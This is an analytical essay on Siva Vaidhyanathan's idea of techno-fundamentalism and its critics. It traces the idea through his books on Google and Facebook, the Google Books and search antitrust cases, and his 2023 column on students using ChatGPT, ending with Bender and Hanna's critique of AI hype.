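# Techno-fundamentalism: Siva Vaidhyanathan's concept and its use against AI boosterism

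## What techno-fundamentalism means and where the term came from

Techno-fundamentalism is an uncritical faith that technology is the best way to solve every problem, including those technology created. The term comes from Siva Vaidhyanathan, an American cultural historian and media scholar who has written books on copyright, Google and Facebook. According to his University of Virginia faculty page, he is now writing a three-volume study of the consequences of artificial intelligence. The term's best-known use is in *The Googlization of Everything* (2011), where he uses it to help explain why the public let Google take over work that libraries, universities and governments might have done.

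### The definition

The idea belongs to the book's second chapter, which its publisher, University of California Press, lists as "Google's Ways and Means: Faith in Aptitude and Technology". "Faith" is the important word in that title. Vaidhyanathan describes people who believe, without asking for evidence, that technology solves every problem and is better than anything else one might try, such as a law, a change of habit, more staff, or leaving the matter alone. He does not object to the almost universal belief that technology solves many problems.

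The clause about problems that technology created matters more than the rest. When a tool does harm, someone with ordinary, revisable confidence in tools would trust that kind of tool a little less. A techno-fundamentalist, who believes technology is the best remedy for any problem, takes the harm as a reason to build a second tool, so nothing that goes wrong can count against the belief.

Robert Jensen, who taught journalism at the University of Texas, wrote about a very similar idea in *Technological Fundamentalism in Media and Culture* (2008). He explains that "fundamentalism" began as the name of an early twentieth-century Protestant movement, and that people now use it for any position that asserts certainty in the unquestioned truth or righteousness of a belief system. Vaidhyanathan needs only this wider sense, so he can call a company techno-fundamentalist without claiming that anyone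 there literally worships technology.

Vaidhyanathan also nearly always mentions techno-fundamentalism alongside market fundamentalism, the belief that markets left alone serve the public best. In the book's opening pages, he names "blind faith in technology and market fundamentalism" (p. xiii) as the real danger, with Google as the leading case. Both a sociological review at The Society Pages and a hostile *Book Review* (2011) by Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, quote that phrase. At the end of the third chapter, Vaidhyanathan again pairs the two, writing of "living so long under the dominance of market fundamentalism and techno-fundamentalism" (p. 113).

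Vaidhyanathan needs both concepts because techno-fundamentalism concerns what kind of remedy to look for, while market fundamentalism concerns who should supply it. A government that responds to every difficulty by building a dam or a database could be techno-fundamentalist without favoring markets. A market fundamentalist might be happy with a thriving trade in human tutors. Together, the two beliefs imply that the answer to any public problem is a product that some company sells.

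The pairing of faith in technology with faith in the market is older than Vaidhyanathan's book. Christianity Today's *silicon values* (2001) is an interview with Paulina Borsook, a former contributor to *Wired* who wrote a critical book on the technology industry's libertarian culture. Asked for the tenets of the industry's "religion", she began with "Technology is the solution to all human problems" and turned immediately to the market.

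That list also shows a weakness in this whole line of criticism. Borsook was summarizing other people's creed in her own words, and few people in the industry would have endorsed her wording. Vaidhyanathan did much the same in a keynote in Milwaukee in October 2009, when he accused Google of techno-fundamentalist hubris. According to Bruns's notes from the talk, *The Googlisation of Everything* (2009), he meant the company's belief that technology can solve all human problems, a belief its users are lured into sharing. The evidence for such a belief is mostly conduct, including what a company builds, what its users accept, and what neither stops to ask. Conduct can be good evidence, but a firm that builds software for everything may do so simply because it sells software. Anyone making the charge therefore has to show that the people concerned passed over an alternative they had reason to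 consider.

### Dating the term

The phrase was in print at least five years before the Google book. The cultural historian Joel Dinerstein wrote in *American Quarterly* in 2006 that the United States is in thrall to techno-fundamentalism, "in Siva Vaidhyanathan's apt phrase". Vaidhyanathan was connected to the journal, as he co-edited a collection on technology in American studies that began as one of its special issues.

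Dinerstein's credit establishes only the latest possible date for the coinage. The term may have first appeared in Vaidhyanathan's second book, *The Anarchist in the Library* (2004), though that book had a different main subject. A blog post of the same name (Slee, 2008) describes the book's central problem as the tension between decentralization, freedom and anarchy on one side and centralization, control and oligarchy on the other. A reader could come away from the book distrusting technical fixes for political quarrels without finding a worked-out theory of techno-fundamentalism. It is safest to say that Vaidhyanathan had the phrase by 2006, used it against Google in a 2009 lecture, and developed it into a full argument in 2011.

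A similar term, "technological fundamentalism", is even older. David Orr, who taught environmental studies at Oberlin College, used it as the title of a 1994 essay in the journal *Conservation Biology*, and Jensen took it up from there. Vaidhyanathan earned his doctorate at the university where Jensen taught, but Jensen credits Orr in his notes and does not mention Vaidhyanathan, so the two versions seem to have developed independently.

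Jensen's definition has two parts, that the increasing use of ever more sophisticated, high-energy technology is always good, and that more technology can eventually remedy any unintended damage from earlier technology. The second part matches Vaidhyanathan's definition almost exactly, and Jensen illustrates it better. Cars gave people freedom to travel but also brought traffic jams, smog and a changing climate. The common response was to keep the car and look for another fuel, which led to ethanol made from corn. Corn ethanol took almost as much energy to produce as it yielded, and it raised the price of food. Jensen notes that *The New York Times* then criticized corn ethanol and recommended more advanced biofuels in the same editorial. The paper did not ask at any step whether people might arrange their towns so as to drive less.

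The two writers differ on what to do. Jensen worries about ecological harm and wants the precautionary principle, under which the people proposing a new technology must show that it is safe before the public has to show that it is harmful. Vaidhyanathan worries about who runs the institutions that hold a society's knowledge. Jensen also answers the common charge that critics like him are "anti-technology". He replies that all human beings use some kind of technology, even if only stone tools, and that critics ask only that people judge a new technology by its effects.

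### The older critics

Dinerstein placed Vaidhyanathan's phrase last in a long list of similar ones. The historian and critic Lewis Mumford wrote of "mechano-idolatry" as early as 1934, and the communication scholar James Carey spoke of secular religiosity. Dinerstein's examples of this faith in technology are smart bombs in the Gulf War, Viagra, Prozac and satellite television. He argued that Americans look to new devices to secure their future and expect technology to relieve hunger and poverty as a fairer distribution of wealth would.

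David Noble, a historian of technology, is one of the two older critics who matter most for Vaidhyanathan's idea. He argued in *The Religion of Technology* that the link between technology and religion is historical. According to Dinerstein's summary, Noble traced the ideology to a European doctrine that mixed millenarianism (the expectation of a coming perfect age), rationalism and Christian redemption, and followed it through the writings of monks, explorers, inventors and NASA scientists. The essay *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes his view that modern technology and modern faith are "neither complements nor opposites". It also usefully distinguishes critics who use religious language as a rhetorical device from those responding to actual religious longing among technologists. Noble meant the link literally, but Vaidhyanathan's term works just as well as a figure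 of speech, which is an advantage because he does not have to prove a historical connection between medieval monasteries and modern search engines.

The other half of the idea came from the media critic Neil Postman. He used "technopoly" for a society that deifies technology, looking to it for authority and satisfaction and taking orders from it. He described technopoly as the last of three stages. Tool-using cultures employ devices for particular physical or symbolic jobs, in technocracies the tools begin to compete with older beliefs, and in a technopoly technology has displaced them. Postman also described a loop that is central to Vaidhyanathan's definition, in which machines produce a glut of information and people then use more machines to manage it. *Technopoly* opens with Plato's story of the god Theuth, who brings his inventions to the Egyptian king Thamus and promises that writing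 will improve memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that the discoverer of an art is a poor judge of the good or harm it will do. The same objection applies directly to a company that assesses its own technology.

Later writers have continued the religious comparison. The historian of technology Sean Johnston (2020), in *The Future for Fixing*, a chapter of his book *Techno-Fixers*, compares the attraction of new technologies to falling in love, and says that a conviction that looks cool and rational has seldom been recognized as emotional. This helps explain how engineers, who test things for a living, could hold the untested belief that Vaidhyanathan's term describes. They may test each device carefully but never test their preference for devices. Greg Epstein, in *Tech Agnostic*, goes further and calls tech the dominant religion of our time. But he also says that "every industry in the world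 is now a tech industry", and a religion that includes every industry is hard to distinguish from modern life in general. Vaidhyanathan's narrower claim, about how people choose remedies, is easier to check.

### Solutionism and techno-chauvinism

Two other terms often appear beside Vaidhyanathan's. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of internet politics, reviewed *The Googlization of Everything* in "Don't Be Evil" (The New Republic, July 2011), but he took his term, "solutionism", from architecture and urban planning. In a piece for Policy Options, he described the fault as recasting complex social situations as neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions. Meredith Broussard of New York University coined "techno-chauvinism" for the idea that technology is always the best solution, better than one that relies on people.

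A hypothetical example shows where the three differ. In a city where too many children miss school, the council buys software that scores each pupil's risk of truancy and messages the parents of those with high scores. A year later, attendance has hardly changed, the software has flagged some of the wrong families, and the vendor is offering an upgrade.

A critic who follows Vaidhyanathan would ask whether the council considered what the same money would have achieved if spent on a later morning bus or a nurse, and whether the school district might do the work itself, without a vendor. The upgrade would interest this critic most, because the council is about to treat the failure of a technology as a need for more technology. The council could answer with its minutes, if they show that it compared the options and agreed in advance on what result would make it cancel the contract.

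Morozov's complaint starts earlier, before anyone chooses a technology, with the decision to treat truancy as a number to reduce. One absent girl is at home looking after a small brother, one boy is hiding from a bully, and another is bored, but the software treats these three situations as one. The Wilson Quarterly's *Technological Fixes* breaks solutionism into steps, the first two of which are inventing a problem and misrepresenting it. According to The New Atlantis' *The Imperfectionist*, solutionists look for a fix without first asking whether anything needs fixing. Even if the software halved absences by frightening the bullied boy back into a classroom with his bully, Morozov would have as much to object to as before, while a follower of Vaidhyanathan would have somewhat less.

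Broussard objects to how the council compared machines with people. It assumed that software would do better than the attendance officers the city used to employ to knock on doors. This is the simplest of the three complaints to test, because the city could put officers in half the schools and software in the other half, then compare attendance.

Techno-chauvinism and techno-fundamentalism are close in meaning. They are even closer as Christopher Mims, the *Wall Street Journal* columnist who brought Broussard's word to a wider audience, uses techno-chauvinism. Mims contrasts technology with changing "our culture, habits or mindset", which covers much more than hiring staff. Vaidhyanathan's term still differs in including the loop, in which people respond to each failure with another device, and the tie to the market.

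### Thierer's objection

In 2018 Thierer argued that techno-fundamentalism, solutionism and techno-chauvinism are variants of what scholars have long called technological determinism, the thesis that technology is the main cause of social change and follows its own course. In the "hard" form of this thesis, technology advances almost independently, and neither society nor government can do much to resist it. Thierer added that there are many softer forms and no clear dividing lines in these debates.

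If he is right, the objection considerably weakens Vaidhyanathan's concept, because Vaidhyanathan would be accusing his opponents, under a new label, of determinism, an old theory that hardly anyone defends. *Technology and the Production of Difference*, a 2006 essay in *American Quarterly*, reports that few historians of technology believe that machines control humanity.

Determinism is a claim about what makes societies change, while techno-fundamentalism is a claim about how people should fix problems. It is easy to find people who hold either view without the other.

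Technological determinists can lack faith in technology, and Mumford is an example. In *The Dialectic of Technology*, a response to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's book *The Wealth of Networks*, Vaidhyanathan (2006) notes that Benkler classed Mumford among the technological determinists. Mumford's admirers may dispute the label, but it is consistent with his attacks on the worship of machines, because a determinist can believe that machines drive history somewhere bad.

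The opposite case is a mayor who regards every technology as a free political choice. She knows that the council could have voted down the truancy software and can cancel the contract next year. But she picks software for every problem without considering anything else, which makes her a techno-fundamentalist even though she has no theory of history.

Thierer also distinguishes between believing that technology has large effects and believing that it is always the answer. He called technology "the fundamental driver of human well-being", but in the same essay he granted that some evangelists go too far when they suggest that innovation can solve all the world's problems, and that they sometimes ignore or ridicule other values, traditions and institutions.

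Vaidhyanathan had criticized determinism separately. He admired Benkler's book but found its view of technology "softly deterministic", though he did not accuse Benkler of techno-fundamentalism. He complained that the book introduces the internet's basic protocols without explaining what their developers wanted or how users adapted them. He wanted to see technologies as contingent things that people fight over, and he pointed to the struggle between companies that lock up digital files and the people who break the locks.

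The same essay does show why Thierer conflated the ideas. In about 2001, Benkler had predicted that file sharing would destroy the major commercial music industry within five years. Vaidhyanathan remarked that five years later, both the industry and Benkler's technological optimism remained. Benkler's prediction combined a belief about causes with a hopeful attitude, and the two often occur together. People who think a technology is inevitable have little reason to compare it with the alternatives. Determinism can therefore lead someone to techno-fundamentalism, although it does not logically require it.

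Thierer's second argument was better. He said it is nonsense to contrast technological solutions with "people-based" ones, because people make technology and have used it to meet human needs since someone first struck two stones together to light a fire. This is a fair objection to Broussard's wording, since the truancy software has programmers behind it and the attendance officer carries a phone. It is a much weaker objection to Vaidhyanathan's version, which does not depend on a border between people and machines. The council must still decide whether to spend its one budget on a software license, a bus or a nurse, and techno-fundamentalism is the habit of choosing the software before considering the alternatives.

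## The argument of The Googlization of Everything, step by step

In *The Googlization of Everything*, Vaidhyanathan describes a whole society making the truancy council's mistake on a much larger scale, accepting a company's technology before anyone had seriously considered what public institutions might do. He spreads the argument over several chapters, but it comes down to five claims:

1. People trust Google's engineering skill and its good intentions.
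2. Public institutions, short of money and confidence, leave a public task undone.
3. Google does the task instead.
4. Google's default settings then shape what people do, while the option to change those settings keeps them content.
5. As people and institutions come to depend on Google, a public alternative becomes harder to build.

### Trust, public failure and defaults

Google earned much of the trust. In an interview for Publishers Weekly's *The Googlization of Books* (2011), Vaidhyanathan recalled that searching for an ordinary word like "Asian" used to bring up pornography, until Google worked out how to filter it. He said that he loved Google and used it every day. He also told an audience of librarians, according to American Libraries, that the company was causing "very little real-world measurable harm". But he worried about how far the trust had spread. One example is Google's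 motto, "Don't be evil", which Morozov's review in The New Republic traces to the company's narrow promise to keep advertisements out of its search results. Google later treated the motto as a guide to everything it did, including its handling of privacy and its dealings with authoritarian governments.

Public failure is Vaidhyanathan's term for public institutions failing to do a public task, which lets a private company step in. He modeled it on "market failure", the economists' term for cases in which markets supply something badly or not at all. *Beyond Competition* (2009), a post on a law blog, used the term two years before the book came out. Vaidhyanathan blames the failure partly on politics. He says the deregulation of the Reagan and Thatcher years and the triumphant mood after communism fell made it hard even to propose that a government might steer a new technology. He also blames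 the institutions. In a talk at the Library of Congress (2011), he said many of them suffered from "a poverty of ambition and gumption".

Vaidhyanathan writes that "Google just stepped into the void" (p. 23), referring to the Web as a whole, but the idea of public failure does not fit the Web well. Preserving books and helping people find them had been public work for generations, so a library that stops doing it has failed. No public body had ever had the job of ranking web pages, and Thierer reasonably asked in his *Book Review* which "other authority" should have done it.

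Once a company has taken on a task, it chooses the default settings, which apply to everyone who doesn't change them. Vaidhyanathan's main example is Street View, Google's collection of photographs of streets and houses. People could ask Google to remove a picture of their home, but only after it was published, and only if they knew about it. Google blurred faces automatically, but Vaidhyanathan pointed out that his neighbors in New York would recognize him anyway, because he is bald, more than two meters tall and used to walk a spotted dog around the neighborhood.

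He calls this kind of power "infrastructural imperialism". De Rivera (2013), in *Siva Vaidhyanathan, The Googlization of Everything (And Why We Should Worry)*, explains that a technology company gains power over people just by designing the terms on which they use its services. MITH's *The Googlization of Surveillance*, a notice for one of Vaidhyanathan's talks, mentions a "one-size-fits-all" model of privacy that Google applied around the world. The model fitted Japan badly because residents in the older parts of Tokyo regard the street in front of a house as an extension of it. After strong protests, Google agreed to photograph the whole country again.

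Vaidhyanathan thinks people put up with this because they could, in principle, choose otherwise. Google's great trick, he writes, is "to make everyone feel satisfied with the possibility of choice" when hardly anyone uses it (pp. 113-114). He also writes, "Settings only help you if you know enough to care about them." Someone who finds a page of privacy options feels in control, and may be less likely to ask for a privacy law than someone who finds none.

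### Google Book Search

Google's scanning of library books troubled Vaidhyanathan most. In late 2004 Google announced that it would digitize books from five major libraries. *A Risky Gamble With Google* (Vaidhyanathan, 2005) reports that the University of Michigan offered its entire collection of some 7.8 million works. Harvard began with 40,000 books, and Oxford and the New York Public Library offered only books that were out of copyright. Readers would be able to see the full text of books out of copyright, but only a few lines at a time of books still in copyright. The project grew quickly. Samuelson, in *Google Book Search and the Future of Books in Cyberspace*, counted more than forty partner libraries and more than ten million scanned books, at least six million of them in copyright but out of print.

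The libraries gave Google access to their books, the catalog records their staff had compiled over decades, and much labor. Google paid for the scanning and gave Michigan a digital copy of each book. Vaidhyanathan thought this a terrible bargain. "Libraries got used, universities got used", he told Publishers Weekly, and he described the project as one of the biggest examples in history of corporate welfare from universities. He also called it privatization. The library writer Walt Crawford considered that an abuse of the language, with some reason, since Google returned the books and the libraries still owned everything they had before.

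In 2005 Vaidhyanathan worried about privacy, privatization and copyright. Michigan's contract did not seem to require Google to keep readers' records confidential, whereas he knew librarians who would rather go to jail than reveal what he had borrowed. His concern about privatization was that Google was very young and might well be gone in a hundred years, while the University of Michigan would still be there. On copyright, he feared that Google would lose in court. Authors and publishers had sued in New York, where the courts tended to favor copyright owners, and a clumsy ruling could have damaged web search as well, because search engines also copy pages without asking.

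Paul Courant, an economist who was Michigan's provost when it joined the project and later ran its library, gave the best answer to these criticisms. Google would scan seven million volumes in about six years, and the university would pay only for storage and its usual library services. Libraries in the Open Content Alliance, a nonprofit effort that critics of the Google deal preferred, were paying to digitize tens of thousands of volumes a year. Courant said he would have liked a charitable foundation to do the work on Google's schedule, and asked whether anyone could name one that would.

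Vaidhyanathan replied in the same Publishers Weekly interview that the cost to libraries had turned out to be significant. He also rejected the premise that nobody else would ever have done the job, arguing that people who want a universal library can write a plan, change the law and raise the money. That may be true over several decades, but in 2005 he had conceded that it "hardly seems like the right time or country" to ask for so large a public commitment. Courant had looked at the alternatives and found them much too slow, so the charge of techno-fundamentalism does not fit him. The idea of public failure fits Michigan's position very well, because the public or charitable program that Courant would have preferred did not exist.

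In October 2008 Google and the authors and publishers who had sued it announced a settlement. The agreement would have let Google sell access to millions of out-of-print books and show Web searchers up to a fifth of each one. Public libraries would have received some free terminals, and universities could have bought subscriptions. The University of Michigan negotiated better terms. Helft (2009), in *Google Book-Scanning Pact to Give Libraries Input on Price*, reported that Michigan would have the service free for 25 years and that libraries lending books for scanning could take disputes over price to arbitration.

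Vaidhyanathan objected that major corporations were making information policy through a class action when Congress should have made it. Others worried about Google's lead. EDUCAUSE's *Google's Book Search* predicted that Google's digital library would be the world's largest and almost certainly the last, because no competitor could catch up in such expensive, labor-intensive work. Microsoft had already given up its own book scanning in 2008.

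Cohn and Hashimoto report in *The Case for Book Privacy Parity* that Judge Denny Chin heard more than two dozen speakers on the settlement in February 2010. He rejected it in March 2011, when Vaidhyanathan's book was already in print. Much as Vaidhyanathan had been arguing, Chin thought that the agreement went too far in rewarding Google for copying without permission, and that Congress should decide who looks after books whose copyright owners can't be found.

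The copyright rulings, though, went against Vaidhyanathan. Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning was fair use, and the federal appeals court in New York agreed in October 2015. The judges reasoned that a searchable index with short snippets gives people information about books without replacing them. Vaidhyanathan had called Google's argument "shaky" and predicted that Congress would restrict fair use if Google won, but it did not. In 2014 the same appeals court had already approved the libraries' use of the scans for searching, so the law now favors anyone, public or private, who wants to build a similar index.

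The public alternatives also made some progress. The historian Robert Darnton, who directed Harvard's library, had proposed a national digital library, free to all citizens, in The New York Review of Books. In *Google's Loss*, Darnton (2011) welcomed Chin's rejection of the settlement as a gain for the public. The Digital Public Library of America opened in April 2013. It mostly directs readers to material that libraries, archives and museums have digitized themselves, and cannot offer the full text of the millions of out-of-print books still in copyright.

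HathiTrust, a shared digital library that Michigan and other universities founded in 2008, is a more awkward case for Vaidhyanathan. It consists largely of scans that the libraries obtained from Google in the deal he deplored. In 2009 he wrote that he would withdraw many of his concerns if HathiTrust became what its leaders predicted. It now holds more than seventeen million volumes.

For books, the weakest part of Vaidhyanathan's argument is his claim that dependence on Google makes a public alternative harder to build, because copyright law does more than Google's head start to keep out-of-print books from readers. In The New Republic, Morozov thanked Google for showing that a global digital library need not take forever or cost a fortune. Campaigners for a public library of this kind can use Google's example.

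### Defaults in the Google search case

Vaidhyanathan's claim about defaults has held up better, and an antitrust case about web search supports it. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Deccan Herald's *This is why Google paid Apple billions to change a single setting* reports that Google paid $26.3 billion for such placement in 2021, more than a third of its parent company's profit. Google probably wouldn't have spent that much if defaults had no effect on which search engine people used.

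Mehta found that about half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts, and that people were free to use other search engines but rarely did. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Microsoft's Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80 percent of searches, compared with about 6 percent across the whole market. Edge users who already liked Microsoft's products must account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

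People do not always stick with defaults. In 2005 Vaidhyanathan wrote that Google handled less than half of American searches and that Microsoft was gaining on it, because Microsoft's search engine was the default in the browser that came with most computers. Enormous numbers of people then abandoned that default. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry. A default is probably strongest when the product is good enough that few people feel a need to switch.

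The case shows that people seldom change a default, as Vaidhyanathan says, but it doesn't support his claim that the chance to change it keeps them content. In Marketplace's *The Google antitrust case raises the question* (2023), the design expert Jared Spool thinks people leave defaults alone often more from fear than from inertia, because they remember once changing a setting, after which everything broke and they could not work out why.

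In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for defaults or show people a screen for choosing a search engine. Google appealed in January 2026. These measures all concern competition between companies, and the court had no reason to ask whether a public institution should provide search, so the case is not evidence for or against the claim about public failure. It gives some indirect support to the claim about dependence, because Mehta found that even very rich companies face high barriers to building a rival search engine, and a public body would face the same barriers.

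### The Human Knowledge Project

Vaidhyanathan's remedy is a public undertaking called the Human Knowledge Project (pp. 204-207). He takes its goal almost word for word from Google's mission statement: to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible. Its planners would debate in public everything such a system needs, from networks, software and file formats to laws, staff and library buildings. Libraries around the world would serve as its nodes. In an extract in The New Atlantis, he says the project might take 10, 20 or even 50 years, and in the book he prefers sources that will work in a century to "a collection of poor images that we can see next week" (p. 204).

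Vaidhyanathan's proposal differs from techno-fundamentalism, although it could look like a publicly owned version of it, with one more enormous technical project as the answer to a social problem. He says that the technology already exists and only political will is missing. He also accepts that, after a few conversations, people might decide that the project is not worth the effort or cost, an option that a techno-fundamentalist would not leave open.

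Vaidhyanathan modeled the plan on the Human Genome Project. He told the librarians that a private company, Celera, had offered to build a database that the public project lacked if it could profit from the data. The scientists refused and built their own just as quickly. De Rivera thought the critique of techno-fundamentalism was one of the best things in the book, but he doubted this comparison because sequencing the genome was a single scientific enterprise, while digitization involves millions of people who constantly produce new information and touches almost every political and economic struggle. He added that drug companies had commercialized the practical uses of the genome anyway.

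Another difference is that governments had been paying for the genome project since 1990, eight years before Celera started, so the scientists could turn the company down. The libraries that signed with Google had no comparable project of their own. The analogy would suit a limited job, such as scanning the books already on the shelves, but Vaidhyanathan wanted a much larger project.

### Objections from Thierer and Morozov

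Thierer found the book insulting, complaining in his *Book Review* that it treats people as "mindless sheep" who need an academic elite to see through Google's tricks. Vaidhyanathan's wording invites this complaint, especially where he contrasts "technically sophisticated" people like himself with the vast majority (pp. 113-114). But his argument doesn't require anyone to be stupid. Someone who leaves their settings alone because the last change stopped their printer from working is behaving sensibly. Vaidhyanathan also counts himself among those at fault, telling *Publishers Weekly* that "the critical faults of the story I tell are ours".

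The charge of central planning is harder to answer. Thierer sees markets as a way of discovering by experiment what nobody could have planned. He doubts that a Human Knowledge Project could have designed Wikipedia, and expects that it would have spent billions trying to improve the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia is an odd example for a defender of markets, since volunteers write it and a charity runs it. Thierer also says that nobody can know which sources of knowledge will still work in a hundred years, though libraries have a better record of lasting than most institutions (the Bodleian opened in 1602). Still, Vaidhyanathan is vague about who would run the project and how its planners would recover from bad early decisions. They could make many, because the plan covers file formats, laws and buildings all at once.

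Vaidhyanathan's weakest reply is on regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agencies that are supposed to regulate them. Thierer points out that economists have their own version of "public failure", the many ways government action misses its aims. Giving the state power over search would also give companies a new reason to lobby it. Vaidhyanathan half concedes this. In the Publishers Weekly interview he joked that Google should do things the old-fashioned way and "hire lobbyists to bribe legislators". If Congress works like that, moving a decision from private litigants to Congress may not make the result much more public. Lobbyists would have less to gain from capturing a publicly funded library than a regulator, because a library has no power over a company's competitors. But Vaidhyanathan complained in 2005 that libraries were struggling with onerous contracts for commercial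 databases.

Morozov shared much of Vaidhyanathan's distrust of Google but thought his remedy missed many of the problems. In The New Republic, he called the Human Knowledge Project "perfectly laudable" but said it does not really address the privacy and surveillance problems the book raises. He found the proposals for public governance of the internet too abstract. He also asked what was imperialistic about "infrastructural imperialism", and said the book does not adequately cover Google's ventures outside America and China. Bookforum (2011), by contrast, praised the book for looking beyond those two countries. The Tokyo episode suggests what Vaidhyanathan may have meant by "imperialism", since Google had applied its own idea of public space to people who held a different one.

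Morozov's most interesting objection is about whether Google was special. Vaidhyanathan says it was like nothing anyone had seen before, yet he explains its power mainly by deregulation, enthusiasm for markets and the decline of public institutions. Morozov thought it "odd and untenable" to conclude that Google was exceptional for reasons that had little to do with Google. He is right that the two claims are hard to reconcile, but Vaidhyanathan could drop the claim that Google was unprecedented without weakening his argument much. If public failure created the opening, another company with enough money and confidence could have filled it, and his argument would apply equally to that company.

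## How Vaidhyanathan and other critics turned the idea on AI

In *Antisocial Media* (2018), Vaidhyanathan turned to Facebook. He blames the company's harm to democracy on its size, on algorithms that favor whatever stirs strong emotions, and on an advertising system so cheap and precise that propagandists can use it as easily as shoe sellers. Facebook is a better example than Google of the part of his definition that concerns problems created by technology, because it caused new harms and then offered to repair them with more software, whereas Google had mostly taken over tasks that public institutions neglected.

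Vaidhyanathan made the connection himself in Democracy Now!'s *A Threat to Global Democracy* (2018), an interview about the book. He described techno-fundamentalism as looking for a technological solution "to make up for the damage done by the previous technology", and called it a very bad habit. He also called the idea that data and technology will save the world "a false religion". At least one reviewer adopted the term. RealClearBooks' *'Antisocial Media' by Siva Vaidhyanathan* (2018) applies it to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder. The reviewer thinks Zuckerberg's bland way of talking hides what Facebook does to politics.

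The book also uses a related term, "techno-narcissism". Front Porch Republic quotes its definition, the assumption that other people's lives would improve almost instantly if only they had "our tools, toys, and techniques" (p. 133). For example, many Western journalists credited social media for the Arab uprisings of 2011. Vaidhyanathan told Democracy Now! that almost nobody in Egypt used Twitter at the time, and that the few who did were mostly informing the rest of the world. He complained to ProMarket that the Obama administration nevertheless championed "Internet freedom" as a solution to the world's problems.

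### Automated moderation

AI entered the argument when Facebook proposed it as a solution to hate speech. In April 2018, Zuckerberg told senators he was optimistic that AI tools would handle the linguistic nuances of hate speech within five to ten years. He had suggested an independent appeals body shortly before, and Douek (2018), in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan*, summed up the change of direction as "out with the court and in with the code".

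Vaidhyanathan told ProMarket that Facebook could neither hire enough people to police 2.2 billion users nor build AI systems "subtle enough to do the job". Users spoke almost 200 languages, and he thought it impossible to build a machine-learning system for each one that accounted for local context. In Pacific Standard's *Understanding Facebook’s Failure to Deal With Hate Speech*, he added that nobody can build moral judgment into an algorithm. He said people make hard choices about acceptable speech at the smallest possible scale, in a church, a classroom or a workplace.

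His best example was Myanmar, where Facebook was looking for Burmese speakers to screen out propaganda against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. By his account, most of the Buddhist majority supported the persecution, so Facebook would have to rely on dissidents whom the government mistrusted. He asked who would write the AI system that was supposed to replace them.

Some of these objections have held up better than others. Language models now work in many languages and pick up context far better than the filters of 2018 did, so "impossible" was too strong. Better software would not solve the problem in Myanmar, because someone still has to decide what counts as propaganda, and if the wrong people decide, a more accurate filter would enforce their decision more thoroughly.

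The charge of techno-fundamentalism also requires an alternative that Facebook passed over, and Vaidhyanathan's was to make the company smaller. He wanted the government to separate Facebook from Instagram, WhatsApp and the virtual-reality firm Oculus, and to limit its use of personal data. He thought Facebook's leaders meant well but would not face the fact that "the problem with Facebook is Facebook". But they did not rely on software alone. In 2020 Facebook set up the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its decisions about posts, much like the court Zuckerberg had proposed and then seemed to drop.

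For the longer term, Vaidhyanathan wanted people to put time and money into journalism, schools, universities and libraries. According to his University of Virginia page, he was himself a board member of the Digital Public Library of America between 2012 and 2018. Sacasas, in *How Facebook Deforms Us*, argues that the remedy fails if Vaidhyanathan's diagnosis is right, because Facebook wears down the institutions and habits that are supposed to restrain it. That is a serious problem for a plan to rebuild civic norms over decades, but less so for breaking up the company, which a court could order without waiting for Facebook's users to become better citizens.

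### The ChatGPT column

In the Guardian article *My students are using AI to cheat* (2023), Vaidhyanathan describes a spring lecture course of 120 students in which his teaching assistants caught four who had used programs like ChatGPT to write short essays. All four confessed and agreed to write the essays again. He said the fakes had been easy to spot because they contained spectacular errors, ignored the assignment or did not sound human. He concluded that "as of 2023, the systems don't work well at all".

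Nobody could fairly say that of the leading models of late 2026. Even in 2023 the evidence for it was thin, because the count of four included only students who were caught and would have missed any essay good enough to fool the teaching assistants.

He also made a stronger claim, drawing on his colleague Rafael Alvarado, who called the systems "good at form; bad at content". He argued that they string together text that statistically makes sense and get things right only by coincidence. But he granted in the same passage that they often seemed to be right, which coincidence does not explain well.

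Vaidhyanathan's response to the cheating is more useful than his verdict on the software. He talked with each student. A techno-fundamentalist university would instead have bought a program to detect machine-written essays, using one tool to catch another. The students all said that other courses and life had overwhelmed them. He then planned to require writing in class and to assign more group presentations, with other students asking the questions. He also planned to have students use the systems in class. They might, for instance, ask for an essay in his style, then look up its sources and check its claims.

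Writing in class will work as a safeguard however good the models get. The checking exercise depends more on their faults. He wrote that the systems were perfect for study "as long as they remain terrible at what they purport to do". With a better model, students would need to know much more to catch a mistake, so the exercise would be harder to teach, though the skill would be more valuable.

The column never uses the word "techno-fundamentalism", but he reasons in the same way, refusing to answer one tool with another and focusing on harm that was already happening. He mentions predictive software that had distorted policing and sentencing, and machine-learning systems in insurance and health care that mostly operated without oversight. In 2018 he had used the word about Facebook and had separately doubted Facebook's AI moderators. Readers of those interviews could easily call the hope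 for automated moderation techno-fundamentalist, but he doesn't make that connection himself. His planned three volumes on AI would be a natural place to do so.

One of the column's arguments fits poorly with his own concept. He dismissed predictions of sentient machines and mass job losses because they assume AI will work as designed, and "most things don't". But people can fail to consider the alternatives even when a product works perfectly. The council with the truancy software would have chosen just as carelessly if the software had worked. Asking what else the council might have done remains a fair criticism however much AI improves, whereas the argument that AI won't work gets weaker with each improvement.

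### Bender and Hanna on hype

Other critics reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con* (2025), which grew out of a satirical podcast. They argue that hype about AI serves the people who sell it. In its introduction to an interview with them, KQED lists among their targets the term "AI", the story that AI is inevitable, and the supposed opposition between boosters, who promise wonders, and doomers, who predict catastrophe.

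Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She cites the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and colleagues for a 1956 research project, which covered programming languages, neural networks and machines that improve themselves, among other things. The proposal also conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In her view, calling this a conjecture let the researchers build on it without defending it.

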